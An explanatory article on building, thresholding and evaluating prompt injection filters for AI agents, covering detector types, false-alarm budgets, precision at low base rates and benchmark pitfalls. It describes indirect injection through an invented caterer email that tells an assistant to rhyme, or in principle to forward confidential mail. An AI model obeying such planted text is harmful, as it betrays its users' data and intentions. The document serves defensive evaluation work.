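# Deploying prompt injection filters: when a filter is ready to release and what risk remains

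## What a prompt injection filter is and where it sits

A prompt injection filter is a component of an AI system that checks for signs of prompt injection, which is text that gets the system to follow instructions its user or operator did not give. These systems run on large language models, which take in text and continue it. Many are agents, which call tools to read email, browse the web or edit files, and so take in a lot of text written by strangers.

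An input filter inspects content before the model reads it. An action filter inspects an action the model proposes, before the system carries it out. Both contain a detector, which is the classifier that produces a verdict, and a rule for what happens when the verdict is bad.

### Prompt injection

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise the morning's email. One message, from a caterer, confirms a lunch order and ends by asking any AI system reading it to write its summary in rhyme. An assistant that treats this line as part of the email will report that lunch is confirmed and perhaps mention the odd request, but one that writes in rhyme has followed the caterer's instruction. A rhyming summary is harmless, but a sender could try the same method to make the assistant forward confidential messages. Anthropic used that example to explain the danger when it launched Claude Opus 4.5.

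The caterer's line is an indirect injection because it arrives in content the system reads. In a direct injection, the user types the offending text. Anthropic's guide for developers, *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections*, treats these as separate threat models, since the user is the adversary in a direct injection but an innocent party the developer wants to protect in an indirect one. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* uses the term only for indirect injections and compares them to phishing. The distinction matters for filter design because the system can ask the user to confirm a strange action when the injection is indirect, but this doesn't help when the user is the attacker.

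Many instructions in email are not injections. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) defines an injection as text in a tool's output that tells the agent to do anything other than what the user asked. A line asking colleagues to bring a laptop to Thursday's workshop does not count because it addresses human readers, although it reads much like an injection. A usable detector has to let such lines through.

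The model cannot sort this out for itself because it has no built-in separation between instructions and data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with attacks on databases that use the query language SQL. For years, attackers could type SQL commands into a web form and have the database run them. Programmers prevented this with parameterised queries, which keep commands separate from data so that the database never interprets data as a command. A language model receives the operator's rules, the user's request and the caterer's email as one sequence of tokens (the word fragments that models work with) and predicts the next token from it. Developers can label the email as data and train the model to give such text less weight. David C argues that these measures impose a distinction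 that the technology does not itself make, and he expects that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection was.

Training still helps a great deal. In July 2026 Anthropic reported a test of browser agents without filters, in which attacks succeeded 31.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 3.70% against the newer Claude Opus 5, both with extended thinking. The rate was 29.7% for Claude Mythos 5 and 0.93% for Claude Sonnet 5, so resistance varies widely even among one developer's recent models. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that the rate for Opus 5 reached zero only with filters on both incoming content and outgoing actions.

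Besides the model and the filter, a system can have hard limits on what it can do. A sandbox, for instance, is a closed environment that restricts which files and networks an agent can reach. Anthropic wrote in a 2026 engineering post that if a password never enters the sandbox, no attack can take it out, whereas classifiers, probes and training only shape what an agent "tends to do". A filter belongs to the second group. David C thinks designers should put more effort into the hard limits than into keeping hostile text away from the model.

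### The path of one item

In a system with an input filter, the assistant calls its email tool, and the tool returns the caterer's email. The system passes the email to the detector before it enters the model's context, which is the text the model works from.

A filter may have to split a long message before scoring it. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, the model card of a small downloadable classifier, gives a window of 512 tokens (somewhat under 400 English words) and advises developers to split longer inputs into segments and scan them in parallel. The caterer's note fits in one window, but a forwarded thread of 2,000 tokens becomes four segments with four scores, and the team needs a rule for combining them. The simplest rule is to flag the thread if any segment looks like an injection. A long document then has more chances than a short one to set off a false alarm, and a team that tests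 only on short texts will not find this out until release.

The detector then produces a score. *Prompt Guard 2*, Mozilla.ai's documentation for the same classifier, describes the output as a label, benign or malicious, with the probability that the classifier assigns to "malicious". This probability depends on the training data, where attacks are usually far more common than in real inboxes, so a score of 0.7 does not mean that seven in ten such emails are attacks.

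Next the system compares the score with the threshold, the value above which the filter flags an item. A common default is 0.5, but the sample configuration in OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection*, the documentation for a ready-made filter, uses 0.7. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed attacks.

When a filter flags an item, the first response is often a second check. Kale and Vishwanath describe the usual arrangement, in which a fast first filter screens everything an agent's tools return and sends only what it flags to a slower check, such as a language model that reads the whole conversation. A false alarm at the first stage then adds about a second of computing, but the input filter has no other chance to catch an attack that the first stage misses, because the second check never receives it.

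An action filter runs the same steps later. After the model has read the email and proposed an action, the system holds that action while a detector scores it.

### Kinds of detector

The small text classifier is the easiest kind to add because it needs nothing from the main model. Meta reports that the 86-million-parameter version takes about 92 milliseconds per 512-token passage and a smaller one takes 19. The classifier is trained on a large collection of known attacks, and it labels text malicious when the text explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, whether or not the attempt is harmful or likely to work. The first version also had a wider "injection" label, but Meta found it too broad to be useful and dropped it. The caterer's request for rhyme does not explicitly try to override earlier instructions, so this kind of classifier might well let it through.

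Such a classifier receives a string of text without the user's request or any information about what the agent can do. The request matters because a user who says "follow the steps in Anna's email" wants the agent to follow instructions in an email, which is the behaviour the classifier exists to prevent. *When Benchmarks Lie*, a February 2026 comparison of detectors, left two text-based guardrails out of its tests on agents because they cannot represent tool schemas, the descriptions of the tools an agent may call.

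A prompted language model can take all of this into account. The team prompts a general-purpose model to judge whether something looks like an injection, and includes whatever context it needs. OpenAI's filter compares each proposed tool call with the user's goal before the call runs, then compares the tool's result with the same goal. For example, it flags an attempt to wire money when the user asked about the weather in Tokyo. However, the median check takes about 1.5 seconds with the default model, and 4 to 6 seconds with the GPT-5 models that OpenAI tested.

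The wording of a judge's prompt can also change its error rates substantially. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) ran four versions of a judge's prompt on about 10,000 harmless texts and indirect injections. One version caught 11% of the injections and wrongly flagged 1.4% of the harmless texts; another caught 93% and wrongly flagged 18.9%. A team that rewrites its judge's prompt has therefore, in effect, installed a new detector. The judge is also a language model reading hostile text, so it has the weakness that David C describes.

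A probe works on the main model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes on its way to the next token. In Kale and Vishwanath's set-up, the model runs once over the conversation, and a simple linear classifier turns the activations at one layer, at the last token before the reply, into a score. The model does most of this work anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. The score is ready before the model starts writing, and *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) points out that this is early enough to block or quarantine the prompt. A probe needs access to the activations, so a model's developer can use one, as can a team that hosts an open model on its own machines, but a customer who reaches a model through a company's interface cannot.

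The activations reflect the whole conversation, which can both help and mislead a probe. Kale and Vishwanath found that probes trained on the usual data had partly learned when in a conversation attacks tend to arrive. On six open models, these probes flagged a median of 59% of harmless moments that matched an attack in everything except the injected text. Adding matched harmless examples to the training data reduced this to 17%. They also trained a plain word-statistics classifier and tested both kinds on applications absent from the training data. The probe caught 82% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, and the text classifier caught 38%, when the threshold was carried over from the training applications. When the threshold was set on the new application's own normal traffic, the probe caught 74% and the text classifier 87%. On this evidence, neither kind is simply better, and where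 the threshold comes from matters about as much as the choice between them.

Unlike these three, the action filter inspects the agent's proposed tool calls. Its detector is often a prompted language model, as in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes a filter for a coding agent (auto mode pairs it with an input probe). This detector receives the user's messages and the proposed tool calls. Anthropic removes tool outputs and the agent's own commentary, so hostile text in a file never reaches the detector. The detector can judge an action without that text, because sending passwords to an outside address that the user never mentioned is wrong whatever prompted it. The drawback is that the detector cannot trace where the agent got its information. If the agent tries to cancel a job whose number the user never gave, the detector cannot tell whether the agent looked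 the number up or made it up.

The action filter also misses injections that need no action. If the caterer's email gets the assistant to rhyme, or to leave a price increase out of the summary, the assistant calls no tool and the action filter has nothing to inspect. Only a defense on the input side, or the model's own resistance, can help against these injections.

### Responses to a flag

What a false alarm costs depends mostly on what the system does next.

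The simplest response to a suspected injection is to block the content. Anthropic recommends that developers pass a tool's output to the model only if a small screening model detects no injection. If an assistant is summarizing emails, a false alarm then withholds a whole email, and the user may think the summary is complete unless the system discloses the block. Blocking an action can be less disruptive. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent receives the reason for the block and an instruction to look for a safer path, so a false positive, in Anthropic's words, "costs a single retry".

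Removing only the suspicious passage keeps the rest of the email. This is often harmless for a summary but a mistake for a translation, because the reader wanted every sentence, including the suspicious one. In translation, editing and extraction tasks, *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) separately scores whether the model carried out an embedded instruction and whether it handled the instruction as part of the material or left it out. If a filter deletes the passage first, the model can't handle it as material, and a false alarm removes legitimate text from the user's document without notice.

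The system can also leave the text in place and warn the model. The input probe in Claude Code's auto mode adds a note telling the agent to treat the content as suspect and to keep to what the user asked for. A false alarm then does very little harm, since the model still has the full text and can carry on with the task. But a correct flag also gives less protection, because the attack is still in the context and the model may follow it.

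Asking the user for confirmation suits indirect injection. Anthropic runs classifiers on the screenshots that its computer-use agent takes, and a flag steers the model to ask the user before it acts. Each false alarm interrupts the user, and frequent prompts can also weaken the protection. Anthropic says Claude Code users accept 93% of ordinary permission prompts, and it worries that people stop reading what they approve.

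Stopping the session is the most disruptive response, since a false alarm can throw away an hour of work. Auto mode stops the agent only after three refused actions in a row or twenty in total. It then asks a human to step in, or ends the process if no one is available.

A false alarm rate that would make a filter that stops sessions unusable may be acceptable in one that only warns. A team therefore can't sensibly set the threshold until it has decided what the filter does when it flags an input.

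### The error rates

Take an invented month of 10,000 emails, of which 100 carry an injection.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless emails | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless items that the filter flags, here 198 of 9,900, or 2%. Recall is the share of attacks that it flags, 90 of 100, or 90%. The miss rate, which some sources call the false negative rate, is the share of attacks that it doesn't flag, 10%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are attacks, 90 of 288, or about 31%, so more than two-thirds of flags are false alarms. The base rate is the share of all items that are attacks, here 1%. Precision depends heavily on the base rate. On a test set that is half attacks, like the 1,000 samples behind OpenAI's published results, the same filter would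 have a precision of 98%.

These measures all count flags. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that make the whole system do what the attacker wanted, with the filter and every other defence in place unless stated otherwise. Suppose the filter flags and blocks 90 of 100 attacks, and the model ignores seven of the ten that get through. Three attacks succeed, so the attack success rate is 3%. If the filter only warned the model, some of the 90 might succeed too, which would raise the attack success rate without changing recall. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* scores detectors separately on attacks that worked and attacks that failed. It does not count an attack as successful if the model only quotes, translates or refuses the injected instruction.

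An attack success rate means little unless the reader knows which defences were active and how many attempts the attacker had. For Claude Opus 4.5 in the browser, Anthropic reported attack success rates of 8.0% for the model alone and 1.4% with its improved safeguards, against an automated attacker that had 100 attempts in each test environment.

Recall is also limited because a team measures it on a collection of known attacks. The collection consists of attack families, which are groups of attacks that share a technique, such as a direct override of instructions or encoded text. High recall means that the filter catches those families in the form they had when they were recorded. The filter may still fail against an attacker who studies it, notices what gets through and changes the attack accordingly, so that ability needs a separate test.

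## False alarms and the choice of threshold

In the hypothetical month of email, one message in a hundred carried an injection, and about a third of the flags were correct. Attacks are probably much rarer in most systems. As they become rarer, the same filter has fewer attacks to catch but raises about as many false alarms, so a smaller share of its flags are correct. Whether an FPR of 1% is tolerable therefore depends on how common attacks are in the system.

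### From error rates to precision

Let b be the base rate, r the recall and f the FPR. Of N items, bN are attacks, and the filter flags rbN of them. The other (1 − b)N items are harmless, and the filter flags f(1 − b)N of those. Dividing the correct flags by all flags cancels N:

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

Suppose a service screens a million items a day and 100 of them are attacks. With 90% recall, the filter flags 90 attacks. With an FPR of 1%, it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless items, so precision is 90 out of 10,089, or about 0.9%. If a person needs a minute to check each flag, one day's flags take 168 hours to check. With the same recall and an FPR of 0.1%, the filter raises about 1,000 false alarms, precision is about 8%, and checking takes 18 hours.

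Even if the filter caught all 100 attacks at an FPR of 1%, precision would rise only from 0.89% to 0.99%. The odds that a flagged item is an attack equal the odds before the flag, here 1 to 9,999, multiplied by r/f, the ratio of recall to FPR. Recall can't exceed 100%, so once it is high, only a lower FPR can improve those odds much. For half of the flags to be real attacks, this filter would need an FPR of about 0.009%, or one false alarm in 11,000 harmless items.

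A team rarely knows its base rate before release, so it makes sense to calculate precision for several possible rates. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) does this for a detector that flagged about 1.3% of ordinary harmless prompts. With the same detector and threshold throughout, the calculated precision is 0.893 if one item in ten is an attack, 0.431 if one in a hundred is, and 0.070 if one in a thousand is.

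### False alarms over a session

A user of an agent doesn't see a million items a day, but may see a task go wrong because of one false alarm. If each harmless item passes the filter with probability 1 − f, then n of them all pass with probability (1 − f)^n, provided the errors are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^n

An agent that reads 50 items through a filter with a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.4% has about an 18% chance of at least one false alarm. At an FPR of 1% the chance is 39%, and at 0.1% it is 5%. To keep false alarms to one such session in a hundred, the team would need an FPR of about 0.02%. If the team split documents into segments and measured the FPR per segment, the number of items in this calculation is the number of segments, not documents.

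The independence assumption is usually wrong, because the items in one session tend to resemble each other. In an extreme case, 1% of sessions belong to security engineers, the filter wrongly flags 40% of the items they read, and nobody else ever gets a false alarm. The average FPR is still 0.4%, but only 1% of sessions contain a false alarm, rather than the 18% expected under independence. Those sessions contain about 20 false alarms each, which makes the filter useless to the engineers. A team with real session logs should count the affected sessions directly and check whose they are.

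### Accuracy, F1 and area under the curve

Common summary scores can look excellent while precision is below 1%.

Accuracy is the share of all items that the filter labels correctly. In the example of a million items, the filter with 90% recall and a 1% FPR has an accuracy of 99.0%. A filter that never flags anything mislabels only the 100 attacks, so its accuracy is higher, at 99.99%, even though it catches none of them.

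F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are high. It accounts for false alarms through precision, which depends on how common attacks are in the test set. The example filter has an F1 of 0.94 on a test set that is half attacks, but only 0.018 on the service's own traffic. Attacks make up 53% of the test set that Shire and Kim used for their headline F1 scores, but a far smaller share of most inboxes.

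The area under the curve (AUC) avoids this problem. The curve plots recall against FPR as the threshold moves from its strictest to its loosest value. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless item, so it doesn't depend on the base rate. But the AUC gives equal weight to every FPR from 0 to 100%, and a filter has to operate below 1%, which is a hundredth of that range. A detector that caught no attacks below an FPR of 1% and every attack above it would have an AUC of 0.99.

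*PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) proposes judging prompt injection detectors by their recall at a fixed, low FPR instead of by AUC, whose limitations security researchers had long known. In its tests, the first version of Meta's Prompt Guard had a higher AUC than a rival classifier, InjecGuard (0.874 against 0.765), but caught fewer attacks at an FPR of 1% (12.8% against 20.4%). At an FPR of 0.1%, Prompt Guard was ahead again, catching 9.4% against InjecGuard's 6.6%. A team therefore has to compare detectors at the FPR it will run, because the ranking can change even between two low FPRs.

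Small differences in AUC can also correspond to large differences in recall at a low FPR. When Jacob and colleagues increased their detector's training set from 1,000 examples to 20,000, its AUC rose from 0.981 to 0.998, while its recall at an FPR of 0.1% rose from 28% to 65%.

### Setting a threshold from a false-alarm budget

To apply this measure, the team first decides the highest FPR it can accept. It then scores a set of harmless items and sets the threshold so that this share of them scores above it. With 10,000 harmless items and a maximum FPR of 0.1%, the threshold goes just below the tenth-highest score. The team measures recall only after the threshold is set.

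Jacob and colleagues built their benchmark from two kinds of request. They treated chatbot messages as harmless because users have little reason to attack themselves. The other kind, requests that an application assembles from its own prompt and outside text, may contain an injection. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on the benchmark's training data and tested it on about 24,000 items from other datasets. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the model detected 65.3% of the attacks, compared with 9.4% for the best of five earlier detectors.

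The table applies their recall figures to the service with a million items and 100 attacks a day.

| FPR | Recall | Attacks caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94.8% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.5% | 87.8% | 88 | 5,000 | 1.7% |
| 0.1% | 65.3% | 65 | 1,000 | 6.1% |
| 0.05% | 47.5% | 48 | 500 | 8.7% |

In the table, lowering the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.5% removes 5,000 false alarms a day and lets seven more attacks past, which is about 700 false alarms avoided per extra miss. Going from 0.5% to 0.1% avoids about 180 per extra miss, and going from 0.1% to 0.05% avoids only 28. The team can stop lowering the rate when one more missed attack would do more harm than the false alarms avoided. The right stopping point therefore depends on how well the model and any hard limits stop attacks that the filter misses.

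Some detectors have no usable threshold at very low false alarm rates. Jacob and colleagues also trained a small version of their detector, with 184 million parameters. The only threshold that met the 0.05% limit on false alarms was 1.0, at which the detector catches nothing.

Their recall figures are somewhat too high because they chose each threshold on the same data they used to report recall. They acknowledge this and recommend using a separate validation set. A team in production has to set its threshold on past traffic, and the FPR on new traffic may differ.

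### The choice of test set

The best detector at a given false positive rate can change with the test set. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) trained detectors on 694 prompts, using methods from simple word statistics to fine-tuned language models. They tested each detector on similar prompts and on three collections from other sources, and repeated the training on three splits of the data.

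On prompts like the training data, a detector based on the language model RoBERTa had the best F1 (averaged over the harmless and attack classes). But at an FPR of 1%, it caught 55% of attacks, while a detector based on DeBERTa, a similar model, caught 74%. On another collection, which pairs attacks with harmless prompts that contain suspicious-looking words, the plain word-statistics classifier had the best F1, at 0.81. At an FPR of 1%, it caught 23% of attacks and the DeBERTa detector caught 35%, but the DeBERTa result had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points across the three splits, so its lead is uncertain.

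A ready-made filter did worse on this collection. Akinrele and Gowda tested the prompt injection scanner from LLM Guard, an open toolkit for protecting applications built on language models. At a false positive rate of 1% it caught none of the attacks, and at 5% it caught 0.3%. On a more conventional collection of injections, it caught 33% of attacks at a false positive rate of 5%, more than the detectors they had chosen for comparison. Someone who saw only the second result would have good reason to install the scanner, but could still find it useless on an application full of harmless text with alarming vocabulary.

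### Harmless text about security

Much of that text comes from people who discuss security for a living or write instructions for AI systems. Shire and Kim designed PIDS-Bench largely to measure how detectors classify it. Their main dataset has 35,000 prompts, about half of them attacks, split so that rewordings of the same prompt never appear in both training and test data. They trained three detectors on this dataset and also tested four ready-made ones. Five extra sets test for specific weaknesses, such as missing attacks in unfamiliar subject areas.

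The set for measuring false alarms contains 1,472 harmless prompts. Of these, 872 come from public collections of instructions and conversations, filtered for topics such as security, system prompts and model behaviour. Shire and Kim had the other 600 written to resemble attacks.

Their strongest detector, a fine-tuned DeBERTa model, had an F1 of 0.988 on held-out prompts from the main collection and flagged 1.2% of the harmless ones. At the same threshold, it flagged 31.4% of the 872 harmless public prompts and 48.1% of the 600 harmless written ones. A simple list of suspicious phrases caught only 3.5% of attacks in the main test but flagged 22.9% of the same 1,472 harmless prompts, so vocabulary alone evidently accounts for a good part of the false alarms. In another example, the word-statistics detector scored a request for help writing a system prompt that resists hijacking at 0.85.

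Changing the threshold did not fix this. Shire and Kim trained five copies of each detector and tested them across the whole range of thresholds. No setting achieved an F1 of at least 0.95 while flagging no more than 10% of the public security prompts, which is still a generous allowance. Among settings that met the F1 requirement, the lowest average share flagged was 22.6%, and the lowest for any single copy was 12.3%.

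In one copy of the DeBERTa detector, 63% of the 1,472 harmless prompts scored at most 0.1, and 32% scored at least 0.9. A threshold can't separate the high-scoring prompts from attacks, because their scores are similar. Rescaling the scores to better estimate probability doesn't help either, because it leaves the items in the same order.

Training on more harmless security text reduced false alarms mainly on prompts that resembled the added text. When Shire and Kim added 419 such examples, the DeBERTa detector's false alarm rate fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on the 600 written prompts, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on the public prompts. The added examples resembled the written prompts, so a team that tested only on examples it had written itself would have thought the problem was solved. Adding examples that match the public prompts might work better, but Shire and Kim did not try this.

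These are stress tests, and Shire and Kim warn that the rates do not estimate a filter's FPR in production, which depends on how common such text is. If 1% of a service's harmless items set off the filter 31.4% of the time and the rest 0.1% of the time, the overall FPR is about 0.41%. That is close to the rate in the 50-item session, but three-quarters of the false alarms come from that 1% of items. An application for security staff would have a much higher FPR, while users of one that handles restaurant bookings might never notice the problem.

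In the same experiment, the threshold that gave the best F1 on validation data ranged from 0.01 to 0.904 across the five copies of the DeBERTa detector, although the copies differed only in their random starting point and performed almost equally well. If a team retrains its detector and keeps the old threshold, the filter may therefore behave differently.

### Thresholds from curated data

A team that has no traffic yet has to set its threshold on other data, often a public collection of tidy, well-formed prompts. Kale and Vishwanath's comparison of a probe with a text classifier suggested that the choice of data matters. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested this directly, but for jailbreaks rather than prompt injection. A jailbreak is a user's prompt that gets a model to produce content it would normally refuse.

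Researchers tested five detectors on four open chat models. Four of the detectors read the model's internal computations, and the fifth, a simpler one, looks for improbable text. The researchers set each threshold to give a false positive rate (FPR) of 5% on 200 curated prompts, then applied it to harmless prompts from real users. One detector, MTK, which compares a prompt's internal representation with stored harmful and harmless examples, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of these real prompts, depending on the model. On a second collection of real conversations, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model had an FPR above 5%. Some error is expected when a threshold is based on only 200 prompts, but most of the results were too far from 5% to be explained by chance. MTK's FPR was also lower when the researchers set the threshold on equally small samples of real prompts.

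Setting the threshold on curated prompts made the MTK detector look better than it was. On Llama 3, with a curated threshold meant to give 5% false alarms, MTK caught an average of 93% of attacks across twelve attack families but flagged 11.6% of real users' harmless prompts. With a threshold set on real prompts, it caught 74% of attacks and flagged 3.2% of those harmless prompts. Part of the higher recall came from a false alarm rate above the intended 5%.

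With the false positive rate (FPR) capped at 1%, the same detector caught 17% of attacks on Llama 3 despite an AUC of 0.962. None of the four detectors that use internal computations caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average on any model. Averages also hide how abruptly detection of a single attack family can change with the threshold. On Llama 2, MTK caught 11% of one family at an FPR of 5.4% and all of it at 7.6%, so a small drift in the threshold could determine whether the filter caught all of that family or only a small part.

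Improving recall on one family can lower recall on others when the FPR budget stays fixed. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced some of MTK's stored harmful examples with examples modelled on a family it was missing, then reset the threshold to keep the same 5% FPR budget. On Llama 3, recall on that family rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average recall on the other eleven fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered recall even on the target family, and average recall on the other eleven fell from 47% to under 10%.

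This study does not provide figures for prompt injection filters. Its harmless items are messages that users typed into chatbots, while an injection filter may mostly read web pages and tool outputs, and its attackers did not adapt to the detectors. But the threshold failed because it was set on one population of harmless text and another population can have higher scores, a problem that can also affect injection filters. The thresholds transferred better, though not perfectly, between the two collections of real prompts, which suggests that even real traffic from another source is a better starting point than curated prompts.

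Commercial filters often come with suggested thresholds. Cloudflare, which sells a filter that sits in front of web applications, assigns each prompt a score from 1 to 99 and suggests a threshold of 20, 30 or 50, depending on how many false alarms the customer will tolerate. A low score means a likely injection, so raising the threshold flags more items. The documentation gives no FPR for any of the three thresholds. Cloudflare advises customers to log the filter's verdicts on their own traffic, review them and adjust the threshold before they start blocking. This review will reveal false alarms among the flagged items but not the attacks that the filter missed, so measuring recall requires a separate test with known attacks.

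### The number of harmless items to test

A low FPR takes a surprisingly large test to demonstrate. Suppose a filter raises no false alarms on n independent harmless items. If its true FPR were p, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. To show that an FPR is below 0.1%, a team needs about 3,000 harmless items with no false alarms. To show that it is below 0.02%, the rate needed for sessions of 50 items, the team needs about 15,000.

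One false alarm raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the team then needs about 4,700 items to support the claim that the FPR is at most 0.1%. With two false alarms, it needs 6,300. A filter with a true FPR of 0.05%, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 items without a false alarm. A team that wants to avoid rejecting such a filter by bad luck should plan for a larger sample from the start.

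Many published tests are too small to support the rates they report. OpenAI's results come from 1,000 samples, of which 500 are harmless, so even a test with no false alarms could only show that the FPR is below about 0.6%. One of Akinrele and Gowda's test sets has only 40 harmless prompts. A single false alarm on that set is an FPR of 2.5%, so recall "at 1% FPR" means recall with no false alarms, which is compatible with a true FPR of 7%. Their set of suspicious-looking harmless prompts has 339, so a 1% FPR allows three false alarms, which is compatible with a true rate of about 2.3%. Jacob and colleagues' test is much larger, but its result at 0.05% FPR still depends on at most 12 harmless items.

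The rule also assumes that the team fixed the threshold before looking at these items. If the team moves the threshold until the false alarms disappear, the count proves nothing, and the team has to repeat the test with fresh items. The items should come from the traffic the filter will handle and be independent of each other, since 3,000 notifications from one mailing system may be little more informative than a dozen.

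The prompts used to measure the false positive rate (FPR) also have to be harmless. An FPR limit of 0.1% allows three false alarms in a sample of 3,000, so three unnoticed attacks that the filter correctly flagged would use up the whole allowance. PIDS-Bench reports a check of 200 of its supposedly harmless prompts, in which one author judged three (1.5%) to be not clearly harmless. Someone should therefore read every flagged prompt before counting it as a false alarm. This takes little time, because a filter good enough to pass should flag only a handful.

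## Tests on known attack families and on unfamiliar data

Once a team has set a threshold, it needs to know which attacks the filter catches at that threshold. Teams usually find out with a static test, which runs the filter on a fixed set of attacks written without feedback from it. A static test is easy to repeat and gives the same result each time, so it works well for comparing two filters or checking that a new version hasn't become worse. Whether the measured recall will hold for next month's attacks depends on how much those attacks differ from the ones in the filter's training data.

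Static tests form a rough ladder, from those that change little about the attacks to those that change a lot.

| Test | What is new to the detector | What a good score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Random held-out split | The individual items | The detector has learned its training collection |
| Held-out dataset | The source of the items, with its style and labelling | Detection does not depend on the quirks of one collection |
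| Held-out attack family | The technique | The detector can catch some techniques it has no examples of |
| Disguised text | The surface form of a known attack | Altered spelling or encoding does not hide the attack |
| New language, domain or format | The setting around the attack | The training carries over to another kind of traffic |

The order is approximate. In Shire and Kim's tests, one detector caught 99% of disguised attacks but fewer than half of the attacks written for a programming context.

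### Random splits and near-duplicates

The easiest test is to set aside a random fifth of a labelled collection, train the detector on the rest and measure recall on the held-out part. But researchers often enlarge a collection by having a language model reword each attack, and a random split then puts versions of the same attack in both the training and test data.

Suppose a collection holds 200 original attacks in five versions each, and a random split puts 20% of the collection in the test set. A test attack has no other version in training only if its four other versions also landed in the test set, and the chance of that is about 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. So nearly every test attack has a reworded copy in training. If the detector catches 99% of attacks that have such a copy and 70% of those that don't, the measured recall will be about 99%, but the team should expect 70% on new attacks.

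The remedy is to keep all versions of an attack on the same side of the split, as Shire and Kim do. If nobody recorded which items share an origin, a team can look for overlapping text. In *GATE AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) evaluate a detector for its vendor, Constellation Network, and group texts that share about 80% of their five-character sequences. They test it once with an ordinary random split and once with each group kept together, and use the difference in F1 to estimate how much the duplicates inflate the score. This check misses heavily reworded or translated copies, as they acknowledge, so a small difference does not prove that the split is clean.

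Scores can be too high when the test attacks are too similar to each other. In Shire and Kim's main test, 39% of the attacks came from templates. Their word-statistics detector had an F1 of 0.966 on the whole test but 0.947 on the prompts from real sources, so they treat the lower figure as their main result.

### Held-out datasets

A detector can also learn to recognise where a text came from. If the attacks in the training data are short prompts from one website and the harmless items are encyclopaedia articles, length and tone are enough to separate them. A random split won't expose this because the test items differ in the same way.

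Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, trained a detector on short standalone prompts and then tested it on realistic documents. It flagged nearly all of the harmless ones, so he concluded that it was detecting the type of text rather than injections, and he discarded it.

To test for this, a team removes one dataset from training and tests on that dataset alone, then repeats this for each of the others. Goehausen and Sousa do this with 16 public datasets. The weakest result came from a dataset built around role-play, which is unlike the rest. For their headline results, they also apply one threshold to every dataset. This is sensible because a filter in production usually has one threshold, and choosing the best one for each dataset produces scores that no single installation could achieve.

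Another approach is to remove the shortcut from the data. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the browser maker Perplexity and two universities, pairs each attacked web page with a copy that lacks the injection. The two pages have the same topic, layout and source, so a detector that relies on these features will score both pages alike.

### Held-out attack families

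A new dataset may contain only familiar techniques. To estimate how a detector will do on a technique that nobody has recorded yet, the team removes every example of one attack family from the training data and tests the detector on that family. The numbers that follow are invented.

| Attack family | In the training data | Tested | Caught | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct override | Yes | 400 | 392 | 98% |
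| Role-play | Yes | 300 | 291 | 97% |
| False context | Yes | 200 | 190 | 95% |
| Encoded text | Yes | 60 | 57 | 95% |
| Fake tool results | No | 40 | 4 | 10% |
| All | | 1,000 | 934 | 93.4% |

The detector misses almost all fake tool results, but its overall recall of 93.4% still looks good enough for release because they make up only 4% of the test. Missing every one of them could lower overall recall by no more than four percentage points. Averaging the recall figures for the five families gives 79%, which is a better warning but still doesn't show that the detector misses nearly all of one family. The team chose the proportions in the test, and attackers have no reason to keep to them. If half of next month's attacks are fake tool results, recall falls to about 53% with the same detector and threshold.

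The remedy is to report recall for each family along with the number of attacks tested. Recall measured on a small family is uncertain. Even if the detector had caught all 40 fake tool results, the team could only conclude, with 95% confidence, that it misses less than about 7% of such attacks.

Even with results for each attack family, a team still needs to test the filter on families withheld from training. Shire and Kim's fine-tuned detectors caught at least 96% of attacks in each of six families, but all six were in the training data. A team that buys a ready-made detector usually can't find out which families the vendor trained on, so it should assume that any published attack collection may have been part of the training.

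The available evidence suggests that detectors are best at catching attack families that use explicit instructions. *WAInjectBench* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared detectors for web agents. Some detected these attacks with moderate to high accuracy, but they largely failed on attacks without explicit instructions.

### Disguised text

Shire and Kim tested their detectors on 405 attacks from their main test that use character-level disguises, which change how words are spelled or stored but leave them readable to a model. The two fine-tuned detectors each caught about 99% of these attacks, and the word-statistics detector caught 97%. Because the training data contained the same kinds of disguise, these results show only that the detectors learned those kinds. A new kind of disguise could evade the detectors much more often.

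Two ready-made classifiers from Meta did far worse on the same disguised attacks. Prompt Guard 2 caught 32%, and Llama Guard 3, which screens for harmful content in general, caught 48%. They caught only 37% and 42% on the main test, so most of their weakness did not come from the disguises. A test of disguised text therefore needs a comparison figure for undisguised text, ideally from the same attacks.

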